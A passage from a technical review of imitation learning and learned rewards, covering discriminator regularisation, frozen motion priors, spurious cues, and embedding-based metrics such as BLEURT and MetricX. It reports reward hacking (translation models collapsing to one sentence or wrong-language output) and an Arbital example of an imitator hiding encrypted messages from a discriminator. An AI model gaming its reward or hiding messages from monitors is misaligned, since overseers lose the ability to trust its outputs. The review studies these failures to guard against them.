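The discriminator gets more training time in these experiments than in practice, where the policy changes after each small update. Diwan and colleagues say it is unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do, and suggest that the constantly changing policy may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

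### Keeping the discriminator smooth

Developers usually restrain the discriminator. A gradient penalty adds a charge to its training loss, based on how steeply its output changes with its input:

penalty = λ ( ‖∇D(x)‖ − 1 )²

The slope is then close to 1 wherever the developer applies the penalty, so the discriminator can't jump from "policy" to "expert" between two nearly identical strides. Its score has to rise gradually between 30 and 60 centimetres, so longer strides in that range earn more reward. The smoothed score no longer equals the log density ratio, even in the ideal case, but the policy can use it to improve.

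Orsini and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with six alternatives. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, worked best overall. The gradient penalty was close behind, as were two standard techniques from supervised learning: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed little or no restraint. Without any of these techniques, the discriminator did best when its learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

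That ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Chirra and colleagues reused Orsini and colleagues' settings on three small games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 without regularisation, 0.76 with weight decay, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. A developer moving to a new kind of task probably has to compare these techniques again.

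Restraining the discriminator also mattered more when the demonstrations came from people rather than a trained agent. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator more easily memorises people's quirks, such as pausing to think. AIRL's reward did better than GAIL's with trained agents but worse on the two tasks with human data. Their explanation is that AIRL's reward sets no limit on the penalty for behaviour the expert never shows, while GAIL's objective is bounded. The bound may help when a robot can't reproduce a person's timing exactly. Two tasks are too few to settle the matter, but most research on these methods has used demonstrations from trained agents.

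A discriminator with a smooth score may still separate people from robots by an irrelevant detail, and the score then gradually guides the policy towards that detail.

### Frozen models of motion

AMP needs a new discriminator for every policy, and that discriminator can't easily be reused. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) took the final discriminator from one running task, froze it, and used it to train a policy for a second running task. The resulting movement was further from human running than that of a policy trained with no reward for natural movement.

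To avoid retraining the discriminator, several teams have replaced it with a generative model that they train on recorded motion in advance and then freeze. Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, blurs the recorded movements with random noise and trains a network to remove it. The network learns a score that is ideally the log-density of the blurred data, plus a constant. Without blurring, 20-centimetre and 30-centimetre strides both have zero density under the expert's data. With a wide enough blur, both have some density, and the 30-centimetre stride has more because it is closer to the expert's. The policy is first rewarded with a heavily blurred score, then with sharper ones as it improves, and the blur increases again if it gets worse.

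Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six movements, training each method five times. The table gives the average error in body position and the average body speed. Speeds closer to the human speed are better.

| Movement | Recordings | Error, NEAR | Error, AMP | Speed, NEAR | Speed, AMP | Speed, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 m | 0.51 m | 1.25 m/s | 1.87 m/s | 1.31 m/s |
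| Running | 26 | 0.62 m | 0.65 m | 3.52 m/s | 3.79 m/s | 3.55 m/s |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 m | 0.32 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 m | 0.82 m | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 m | 0.41 m | 0.33 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 0.73 m/s |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 m | 0.58 m | 0.53 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 1.05 m/s |

NEAR did about as well as AMP when given many recordings and worse when given only one. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of human movement, while a discriminator only has to separate two sets. NEAR's reward also became less predictable at the sharper settings, where part of the policy's movement could suddenly fall outside the region that the score covered well.

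Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), a 2025 method, uses a frozen diffusion model to compute the policy's reward. SMP adds noise to the policy's movement at three fixed levels, and the model predicts that noise. The prediction is more accurate when the movement resembles the model's training data, so a smaller error gives a higher reward.

FMP, Cheng and colleagues' own method, uses a flow-matching model instead. Such a model learns to carry random noise ε to a real movement x along a straight line:

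x_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ x

The blend is pure noise at τ = 0 and the original movement at τ = 1. During training, FMP takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, blends it with noise to an intermediate τ, and uses the frozen model to take the blend from there to τ = 1. The result is a more natural version of what the robot just did, and the reward is higher the closer the robot's movement was to this version. Developers can inspect the corrected movement and apply the reward to only part of the body, such as the legs.

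Cheng and colleagues compared these methods on a humanoid robot that had to run to a goal or follow steering commands. They measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of the robot's movements with those in recordings of people. A value of 1 equals the distance between two samples of the recordings.

| Reward for natural movement | Running to a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
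| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, trained with the policy | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, frozen after the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 | 4.04 |

A single frozen SMP or FMP model was used for both tasks, and all the policies completed them about equally well. Freezing a generative model therefore removes the shifting reward and the repeated training. But AMP, which trains its discriminator alongside the policy, produced movement two to three times closer to the recordings.

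### Density problems in frozen motion models

A frozen model of motion doesn't register which movements the policy overuses, so it lacks the discriminator's automatic protection of variety. NEAR's reward is a density reward by design, and SMP and FMP have a similar weakness. This is easiest to see with a single feature of movement, such as knee height, that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the data. Suppose the model is perfect and blends the policy's value x with an equal share of noise. The average squared errors that reduce the reward are then

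SMP: 0.25 + 0.25x²

FMP: 0.50 + 0.086x²

Both are smallest at x = 0, so the best policy always holds the knee at its average height, even though the height of people's knees varies. A perfect imitator, for which x² averages 1, has twice the error of this policy under SMP and 17% more under FMP. FMP therefore has a weaker bias toward the average, but still has one. A discriminator trained alongside the policy would soon learn that a knee always at average height comes from the policy, and would then give it a lower reward.

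This may partly explain why AMP stayed closer to the recordings, though the methods differ in other ways too. NEAR may also have a problem related to that of the video-based density reward described earlier, which led some robot arms to stand still. NEAR's policies hardly moved during the punch. During the mummy walk, their speed averaged 0.33 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.40, so some of the five runs probably barely moved. Diwan and colleagues took these averages from the 20 highest-reward trajectories, so the reward had not penalised the lack of movement much. They don't discuss this, and with a single recording the model may simply have been poor.

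A frozen density also depends on how the developer measures movement, as Le Lan and Dinh's argument about units implies. FMP scales each feature by its range in the recordings, so a rare extreme value makes ordinary errors in that feature count for less.

Discriminators, too, can reward movements that are natural but wrong for the moment. Cheng and colleagues trained a humanoid to return tennis balls, with a task reward only around the moment of contact. With a general model of tennis movements, the robot hit 7% of balls under FMP, 2% under SMP and 3% under AMP, compared with 8% with no reward for natural movement. When the model or discriminator also received the intended point, direction and time of contact, these rates rose to 81%, 80% and 59%. AMP's movement was again the closest to the recordings, with a Fréchet distance of 5.6 compared with 14.5 for FMP and 17.9 for SMP, but AMP didn't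 hit the most balls.

Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, make a similar criticism of AMP and SMP. Both compare the policy with the whole set of recordings, which can bias the policy towards the most common movement in the set. If most recordings show walking, the reward may favour walking even when the target is far away and running would be better. Mo and colleagues use the policy's successes to learn which recordings suit each situation, and give those more weight. This improved performance on all five tasks they tried, with generally smaller gains for SMP than for AMP. The method relies on the task reward to identify successes, which resemblance to the recordings can't do.

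## What a discriminator picks up wrongly and what it cannot see

A discriminator learns to tell an expert's recordings from the policy's, using labels that don't indicate which differences matter. It may separate the two by the lighting or the colour of a robot's arm, and it may miss a difference that people care about. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) states that imitation from video can succeed only if the discriminator's features ignore differences between the expert's surroundings and the policy's but still contain the information needed to complete the task.

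### Extra blocks and different arms

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily the first error arises. A simulated robot arm had to lift a red block using two cameras and its own sensors. People recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. The team scored each policy by counting the steps in each 200-step episode during which the task was complete.

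GAIL performed satisfactorily when the red block was alone, but failed when the researchers added a blue and a green block that the robot could ignore. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before. The extra blocks gave each demonstration a distinctive starting layout, so the discriminator could memorise 100 layouts instead of judging the lift. In a version without the researchers' full remedy, the discriminator gave the training demonstrations nearly the maximum score and 25 new demonstrations only about 0.25.

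A discriminator can exploit a difference in the robot's appearance even more easily. When the arm in the demonstrations looked different from the policy's arm, GAIL didn't learn to lift the block at all.

Żołna and colleagues tested what a policy can learn from such a discriminator by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. With only the red block present, the policy still reached about half the score of their best method, probably because it also trained on the stored demonstrations and their rewards. With the extra blocks, it averaged less than 5 out of 200.

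The policy in these experiments could not control the irrelevant feature. A policy that can control it may pursue it instead of the task. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, adapt a well-known example in which a classifier tells cows from camels by the background. They suggest that a camera operator rewarded by a similar classifier might end up filming scenery with no animal in it.

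### Why the error worsens as the policy improves

Early in training, a robot arm misses the block, so the discriminator can tell its behaviour from the expert's. As the policy improves, the two become harder to tell apart, and the discriminator increasingly has only irrelevant differences to separate them by.

Suppose the expert lifts the block in 99% of recordings, and a lamp unrelated to lifting is visible in 90% of the expert's recordings and 10% of the policy's. The table shows how much each feature adds to an ideal discriminator's logit when it is present rather than absent.

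| Policy's success rate | Block lifted | Lamp visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 0 | 4.4 |

The reward for lifting shrinks to zero as the policy's lifting comes to match the reference data, but the lamp's effect on the reward stays the same. Since the policy can't control the lamp, the reward becomes mostly noise.

Żołna and colleagues slowed this process by ending a training episode early if the discriminator's score stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This kept successful frames rare in the policy's data, so the discriminator could keep treating a lifted block as a sign of the expert. With a different robot arm, early stopping was enough to reach human performance at lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube.

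### Making the discriminator fail where it should

Early stopping did not solve the problem of the extra blocks. For that, the team collected frames that held almost no information about the task, such as the first ten of each episode, and trained the discriminator to do no better than chance on them. Its training objective became

(success at classifying all frames) − λ · (success at classifying the uninformative frames)

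The second term applies only while the discriminator's accuracy on the opening frames is at least 50%. The team set λ to 1. If the discriminator recognises the expert by arm colour or block layout, it can also do so in the opening frames, so relying on these features no longer helps it.

The team also randomly varied the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images to discourage memorisation. The table gives the approximate best scores, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training.

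| Blocks | Random image changes | Early stopping only | Early stopping and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Red only | No | 115 | 165 |
| Red, blue and green | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Red, blue and green | No | 5 | 10 |

With three blocks, the constraint made the difference between failure and success, but only in combination with the random image changes.

Developers don't need to list the irrelevant features in advance, but those features have to appear in the chosen frames. A person's habit of hesitating before gripping a block would not show up in the first ten frames, so the discriminator could still use it. Including more frames would eventually remove useful information too. In two other tasks, using the first 1 to 20 frames worked well, and performance fell gradually with more.

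### Limiting how much information gets through

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much the discriminator could learn about each input. An encoder turns the input into a bell curve instead of a single point, and the discriminator receives a random draw from it. The training objective keeps these curves close to a standard one:

average KL( curve for this input ‖ standard curve ) ≤ I

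A discriminator needs one bit of information to tell two equally common classes apart without error. If the limit I is below one bit, the discriminator can't separate expert and policy perfectly, which also eases the problem of the overly accurate discriminator described earlier.

The team trained a simulated humanoid to copy single recordings of human movement. The table gives the average error in joint angle, in radians.

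| Movement | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

These policies learned from body positions, which leave little room for irrelevant cues, so a test with video is more relevant here. The humanoid had to learn to run from video of a simulated runner, and only the version with the bottleneck succeeded. Its discriminator responded mainly to patches of the image around the runner, while GAIL's showed less of a pattern. The scenes were synthetic, so the test provides little evidence about how the discriminator would handle the clutter of real video.

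A bottleneck limits how much information a discriminator can use, but not what kind. Żołna and colleagues argue that general restraints like this can't stop a discriminator from using features that differ systematically between expert and policy. If the expert's arm is always grey and the policy's is always red, a discriminator limited to half a bit of information can still be right 89% of the time from colour alone. Training would then do little to make it use any other feature.

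### Looking for cues that hold everywhere

Ovinnikov and Buhmann try to remove irrelevant cues by comparing several settings, such as demonstrations from different laboratories. A lamp might be visible in nearly all of one laboratory's demonstrations and half of another's. The discriminator should then be more confident about the lamp in the first laboratory than in the second, so no single level of confidence suits both. Their penalty detects this mismatch:

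penalty = λ · ( slope of the loss when the logit is multiplied by w, at w = 1 )²

If making the discriminator slightly more or less confident would reduce its loss in some setting, the slope of the loss there isn't zero, and training adds a penalty. This pushes the discriminator towards features that are equally reliable in every setting.

The results are mixed. In a simple navigation task where the experts reached their target through different intermediate points, Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive, but in their own figures it improved the average score in only 16 of 32 comparisons. With four simulated walking and running robots, it improved the average in all 16 comparisons with an unpenalised discriminator. For example, a four-legged robot trained with GAIL's reward scored 2,163 without the penalty and 4,291 with it, close to the expert's 4,304.

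The robot tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant cue, so these gains may come from steadier training in general. The penalty also can't help with a cue that is the same in every setting. For example, if people's arms appear in all the demonstrations and never in the policy's recordings, an arm reliably identifies the expert in every setting.

### Not treating every attempt as bad

Xu and Denil (2020), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trace the problem to GAIL's labels, which mark everything the policy does as negative, including its successes. If the policy succeeds in half its attempts, the discriminator is trained to tell those successes apart from the expert's, even though they look alike.

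They treat the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture, with a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures. No one has to sort the attempts, because the expert's data show what successes look like. Let L be the average loss from labelling data as failures. Then

(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(all policy data) − η · L(expert data)

The discriminator trains on the right-hand side because, unlike the left, it can be calculated. If the discriminator confidently rejects every frame from the policy and accepts every frame from the expert, the first term is nearly zero and the second is large, so the estimated loss on failures becomes negative. A real loss cannot be negative, so this is a warning of memorisation, and training then reverses that part of the update.

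On an easy walking task, all the methods came close to the expert. On a task of lifting a toy banana from camera images, the new method nearly matched the expert and learned much faster than GAIL with randomly altered images. On a cube-stacking task, its best performance was far above GAIL's but below the expert's. It also beat GAIL when the irrelevant objects changed from cubes in the demonstrations to longer blocks in the policy's training.

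The method doesn't fully prevent memorisation, and performance on the two robot-arm tasks eventually levelled off and then declined. One likely reason is that Xu and Denil kept η fixed, although the share of successes rises as the policy improves. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure when η was too low and as a success when it was too high.

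### Asking the human to meet the policy halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations instead of the discriminator, by having the human carry out the task in a way that is easy to imitate.

A companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the policy can't learn to. The discriminator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. A policy trained to chase stars could then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano proposes that the human inspect the discriminator, stop collecting stars and keep playing well. The discriminator then trains again on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats.

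The human always has to complete the task, so a discriminator that can recognise success rewards the policy for succeeding. The process works only if the human and the policy have at least one way of doing the task in common. If the human can only walk and the policy can only crawl, neither can move like the other. Christiano suggests that software could help, for example by letting the human direct a computer-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

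This approach suits habits that the human can drop, like collecting stars or pausing to think. It doesn't help with the appearance of the human's arm, although demonstrating through the robot would hide that. It also takes a lot of human work, and the person has to understand what the discriminator has learned, which is harder when the discriminator is a large neural network than when it is a short list of weighted features.

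### When the discriminator is not the culprit

A policy can fail even when the discriminator has learned a correct cue. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The policy became passive and drifted towards the centre. The discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball, but moving the peg closer raised the discriminator's output, D, only from 0.50 to 0.52.

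The expert never commanded a speed above 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the policy could command up to 1.0 and used that maximum on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone. But a discriminator that fully used this difference would have been right almost every time, and theirs was right only 55–60% of the time. They had also paused the discriminator's training whenever it became too accurate on the policy's moves, so the cause remains unclear.

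Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, found another possible cause. They trained a robot-arm policy to imitate recordings of a stronger policy putting objects on a plate. Their first discriminator received the robot's state and actions, and its accuracy soon approached 99.8%, but the policy's success rate fell slightly, from 26.2% to 25.4%. They then restricted the discriminator to the arm's eight joint positions and made other changes to its training. The discriminator's accuracy fell to about 78%, but the policy's success rate was 26.2%, no better than at the start.

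The success rate rose to 68.8% only after Zhu and Wang made the policy's learning rate 25 times larger, and a later run with more updates per batch reached 76.6%. The restricted discriminator had apparently been giving useful rewards to a policy that was learning too slowly to benefit. They didn't try the original discriminator at the higher rate, so it's unknown how much the restriction helped.

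### From indistinguishable to acceptable

The eight joint positions don't include any object's position, so Zhu and Wang's discriminator couldn't detect whether anything reached the plate. It still worked, presumably because an arm that moves like the teacher's usually moves the object too. But a policy can also exploit what its scorer can't observe. In a separate experiment, Xu and Denil trained a reward model on frames labelled with the task's real reward. One robot dropped the banana and kept getting high predicted reward because its gripper was outside the camera's view.

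Missing information matters most when developers rely on a discriminator for safety. The basic argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The human's behaviour is acceptable.
2. No discriminator of a given power can tell the imitator's behaviour from the human's.
3. If the imitator did something unacceptable, a discriminator of that power could tell, because the human never does such things.

It follows that the imitator's behaviour is acceptable. People can easily overlook the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

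Whether the first premise holds depends on the situation, because an action that was fine when the human took it may be harmful in another. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) warns that adversarial methods often copy a teacher so closely that they follow its path even when that path no longer suits the circumstances.

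The second premise would be very strong if the discriminator had no limits. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that a policy must be the same as the expert's if an arbitrarily powerful discriminator can't tell them apart. But real discriminators have limited networks and data. If an imitator behaves exactly like the human except for one disastrous output in a million, even a perfect discriminator, shown one output at a time, could identify the source only 50.00005% of the time. A developer who measured that accuracy would conclude that the imitation was flawless.

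### Cat drawings with hidden messages

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* challenges the third premise with an example of steganography, which is hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. In the example, a human always produces photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs containing hidden messages that the discriminator can't detect.

Suppose a photograph has a million pixels, each with three colour values, and the last binary digit of each value is random camera noise. The imitator could replace these three million digits with an encrypted message about as long as a short novel. With good encryption, the message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. The second premise is true for any discriminator that can't break the encryption, but the third is false if the messages do harm.

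The same article gives an example where a discriminator works well. Humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles, and an imitator can't. The discriminator can easily catch the imitator by checking each row, column and box, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle itself, because checking a Sudoku is easier than solving it. The safety argument is much stronger for failures like the wrong Sudoku than for failures like the hidden message, since a message is easier to hide than to find.

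In the example, an encrypted message and ordinary noise get the same score from the discriminator, so the reward favours neither. This shows that passing the discriminator's test doesn't rule out hidden messages if something else encourages them, but it doesn't show that imitators are likely to hide messages.

### Scoring the human's actual answer

Arbital's proposed alternative, called retrodiction, has the imitator output a probability distribution instead of a single answer. The imitator's score is the log-probability it assigned to the human's actual answer, as in supervised fine-tuning and some of the reference-answer rewards described earlier.

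Hidden patterns now lower the imitator's score. Suppose the last digits of the human's photographs add up to an even number half the time, and the imitator's distribution makes the sum even 90% of the time as a secret signal. This lowers its average score by 0.51, even if no discriminator could have found the pattern. If the distribution matches the human's exactly, ordinary software can draw the picture from it at random, so the imitator cannot choose the noise.

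The first of two drawbacks Arbital lists is that calculating the probability of a behaviour may be much harder than imitating it. For example, a person can easily pick two large prime numbers and multiply them, but to calculate how likely that person was to produce a given number, a model might have to factor it, which is far harder. An efficient way to imitate a behaviour doesn't guarantee an efficient way to calculate its probability.

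The second drawback is that the score doesn't measure how good the imitation is in absolute terms. A low log-probability could mean that the imitator can't solve Sudoku puzzles, or that the human's answers are hard for anyone to predict. A discriminator could distinguish these cases by finding mistakes in the imitator's grids.

Rare failures also remain a problem, because retrodiction penalises an imitator for taking probability away from human answers, and rare failures take away very little. If an imitator matches the human 99% of the time and produces harmful pictures in the other 1%, its average score falls by only about 0.01.

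### Does imitation remove the incentive to cheat?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI subjectively rates how likely different training methods are to make an AI system exploit the helper models that train or check it. It rates imitation learning low on incentive for exploitation and low to medium on overall risk, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward high on both. FAR.AI reasons that an imitator only has to match a set of demonstrations, so the closest thing to reward hacking is overfitting to them.

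This is convincing for supervised imitation, where the score comes from the human's own answers and there is no separate judge to exploit. FAR.AI's examples are behavioural cloning and supervised fine-tuning. In adversarial imitation, a helper model supplies the reward that the policy trains to increase, and this is the difference that matters most in FAR.AI's analysis. FAR.AI places inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of GAIL, in the high-risk group.

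Unlike most learned rewards, a discriminator that trains alongside the policy can learn to reject a new trick without human labels. FAR.AI warns that a system may exploit an ordinary reward model faster than people can correct it. Automatic correction is quicker, but it works only against tricks the discriminator can learn to recognise.

The low rating therefore doesn't apply to adversarial imitation in general. The policy that chased stars had a strong incentive to pursue the wrong feature. The imitator that drew cats had no incentive to hide messages as long as resemblance was its only reward, but a second reward could create that incentive. Developers often add a second reward, such as the one for returning the ball in the tennis experiment described earlier. If a departure from human behaviour increases the second reward and the discriminator can't detect it, the policy can gain that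 increase without losing any of the reward for resemblance.

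## Rewards for closeness in an embedding space

A similarity reward compares an output with one particular reference, such as the human review of the same visit, while a discriminator compares it with the reference data in general. This should make it harder to score well with a generic review that any diner might have written. The comparison usually relies on a frozen scoring model that other researchers trained for another purpose, so the reward can't adapt to new tricks as an up-to-date discriminator can.

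### How the scores work

The simplest similarity reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two whole outputs. The two can be different kinds of data, such as an image and a sentence. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gives an image and a matching sentence similar embeddings, so a developer can reward an image generator or a robot for matching a written description.

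A single embedding for a whole text loses detail. BERTScore, a metric from 2019, gives each token its own embedding, which also depends on the words around it. For a reference with tokens h₁ to hₘ and an output with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it computes

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos( e(hᵢ), e(yⱼ) )

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos( e(hᵢ), e(yⱼ) )

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is high when the output covers everything in the reference, and precision is high when the output contains little else. F1 is high only when both recall and precision are high.

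Suppose the human review reads "The lamb was dry". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that matching words have a similarity of 0.95 and that "tough" and "dry" have a similarity of 0.7. The word "not" has a similarity of 0.6 to its best match, and each unrelated word has a similarity of 0.5 to its best match.

| Output | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamb was tough | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
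| The lamb was not dry | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The lamb was dry, plus 12 unrelated words | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

"The lamb was not dry" contradicts the review but gets a higher F1 than "The lamb was tough", which nearly agrees with it. The 12 extra words in the padded output don't reduce its recall, which shows the danger of using recall alone.

BARTScore (2021) scores an output with a text-generating model instead of comparing embeddings. The score is the average log-probability of the output given the reference, of the reference given the output, or a combination of the two. This makes it more like a density reward, though developers use it for the same purpose as BERTScore.

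BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are learned metrics for translation. A network takes the translation and a human reference as input and predicts the rating a person would give. COMET also takes the source sentence, and MetricX can use the source, the reference or both. These metrics agree with people's ratings better than word-matching formulas do, but their design doesn't guarantee that a translation identical to the reference gets the highest score.

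### Differences that don't change the score

Two outputs with the same embedding earn the same reward, whatever else distinguishes them. If y and y′ are two such outputs, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π₀(y) / π₀(y′)

Training does not change the relative frequency of outputs that have the same embedding. Suppose an encoder ignores prices, and the starting model gets the price wrong in one review out of ten. Among reviews that are otherwise alike, the trained policy will still get it wrong one time in ten.

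A blind spot of this kind limits what training can improve, but doesn't by itself make the policy worse. It becomes harmful if something else favours the wrong version, such as a second reward or the wrong version being easier to write. It is also harmful if a meaningless change raises the score slightly, because training then pushes the policy towards that change.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested models that score how closely recordings of a game-playing agent match written instructions. They altered matching pairs by negating the instruction ("do not…"), playing the recording backwards, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting off half of a two-part task. The similarity scores stayed high even though the recordings no longer fulfilled the instructions.

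*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger flaw, which is that BLEURT can give a high score to a translation unrelated to the reference. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1. One clumsy German passage praising a hotel's location and staff scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". The paper also cites a 2022 study by Amrhein and Sennrich, who found that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names.

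### One translation for every sentence

Yan and colleagues found the hotel passage by training a translation model for high BLEURT scores. They first trained the model on human translations. Then they had it write 12 candidate translations of each sentence and shifted probability towards the candidates that the metric scored highest. This method, called minimum risk training, maximises the average reward over the candidates. They repeated it with several metrics and six language directions.

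The table shows how the scores changed for English-to-German translation, measured when the rewarded metric peaked. BLEU counts word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
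| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

After training on BLEURT, the model gave the hotel passage as its translation of more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, in two versions that differed by one capital letter. The entropy of its translations was 6.58 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 96 sentences. The entropy of the human translations was 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences.

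A model trained on BARTScore to translate from German to English often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Two versions of this, with different numbers of repeats, made up 278 of its translations.

The hotel passage probably came from the training data. Yan and colleagues found many near-identical hotel reviews in the English–German texts, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suggest that BLEURT scores them highly because its training data came partly from similar texts, but they didn't test this by retraining BLEURT.

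The "Mallorca!" translations look more like the repetition that density rewards encourage. When the team rewarded only the probability of the reference given the output, the model learned endings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Recall has the same weakness in the lamb example.

BERTScore caused no collapse, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The model reached its highest BERTScore after 100 training steps and its highest BLEURT score after 5,750, so training had much less room to raise BERTScore. BLEURT itself caused no collapse in translation into English, where its score peaked within 550 steps. Yan and colleagues also warn that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

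They found two remedies. One was to keep training on human translations alongside the metric, with a weight of 40% to 60% on each. The other was to reward a combination of BLEURT and either BERTScore or COMET. Both combinations returned the entropy of the translations to 11.55 bits. The combination with COMET also raised COMET by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone did. These comparisons relied on automatic metrics, not human ratings.

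### Holes in newer metrics

Translation metrics have improved since 2023, but policies still exploit them. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to translate between about 100 languages. Many of these languages have few human translations, so the team used MetricX to compare each translation with the source sentence instead of a reference translation.

MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In the team's example, the model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08 and a Chinese translation with added content −2.05. xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, scored the Korean translation at 97.9.

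Training on MetricX alone raised the rate at which LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%. A small KL penalty during training didn't prevent this. According to Liu and colleagues, such models can end up repeating the source sentence, which gets a perfect score when the metric compares it with itself.

A model with half a billion parameters exploited MetricX differently, by writing every translation twice. The larger models never did this. MetricX can also take a reference, which its developers place in the same string of text as the translation, so the second copy apparently served as a reference that the first matched perfectly.

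Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two additions:

r = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language

r = MetricX + 20 · F1 otherwise

Here F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation align. An encoder embeds every word in both, and two words count as aligned if each is similar enough to the other. Precision is the share of the translation's words that align with a word in the source, so added content lowers it. Recall is the share of the source's words that align with a word in the translation, so omissions lower it.

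The word alignment created a new way to hack the reward, because a word copied from the source aligns with itself. The team therefore used another program to find and remove passages in other languages before calculating F1.

The table compares the repaired reward with simpler versions. The quality scores cover translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works across languages. In the xCOMET column, translations into the wrong language get the lowest possible score. Human translations averaged 62 tokens.

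| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check added, xCOMET rose by five points, but overlap with human translations fell below its starting level. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to content the model added. A developer relying on xCOMET would have considered this model the best of the four, perhaps because xCOMET and MetricX miss similar errors.

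People preferred the fully repaired model's translations to the starting model's. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they chose the repaired model's translation 42% of the time and the starting model's 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. They didn't compare the fully repaired model with the version that lacked word alignment, so the evidence for including word alignment comes mainly from overlap and length.

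### Critiques that flood and repeat

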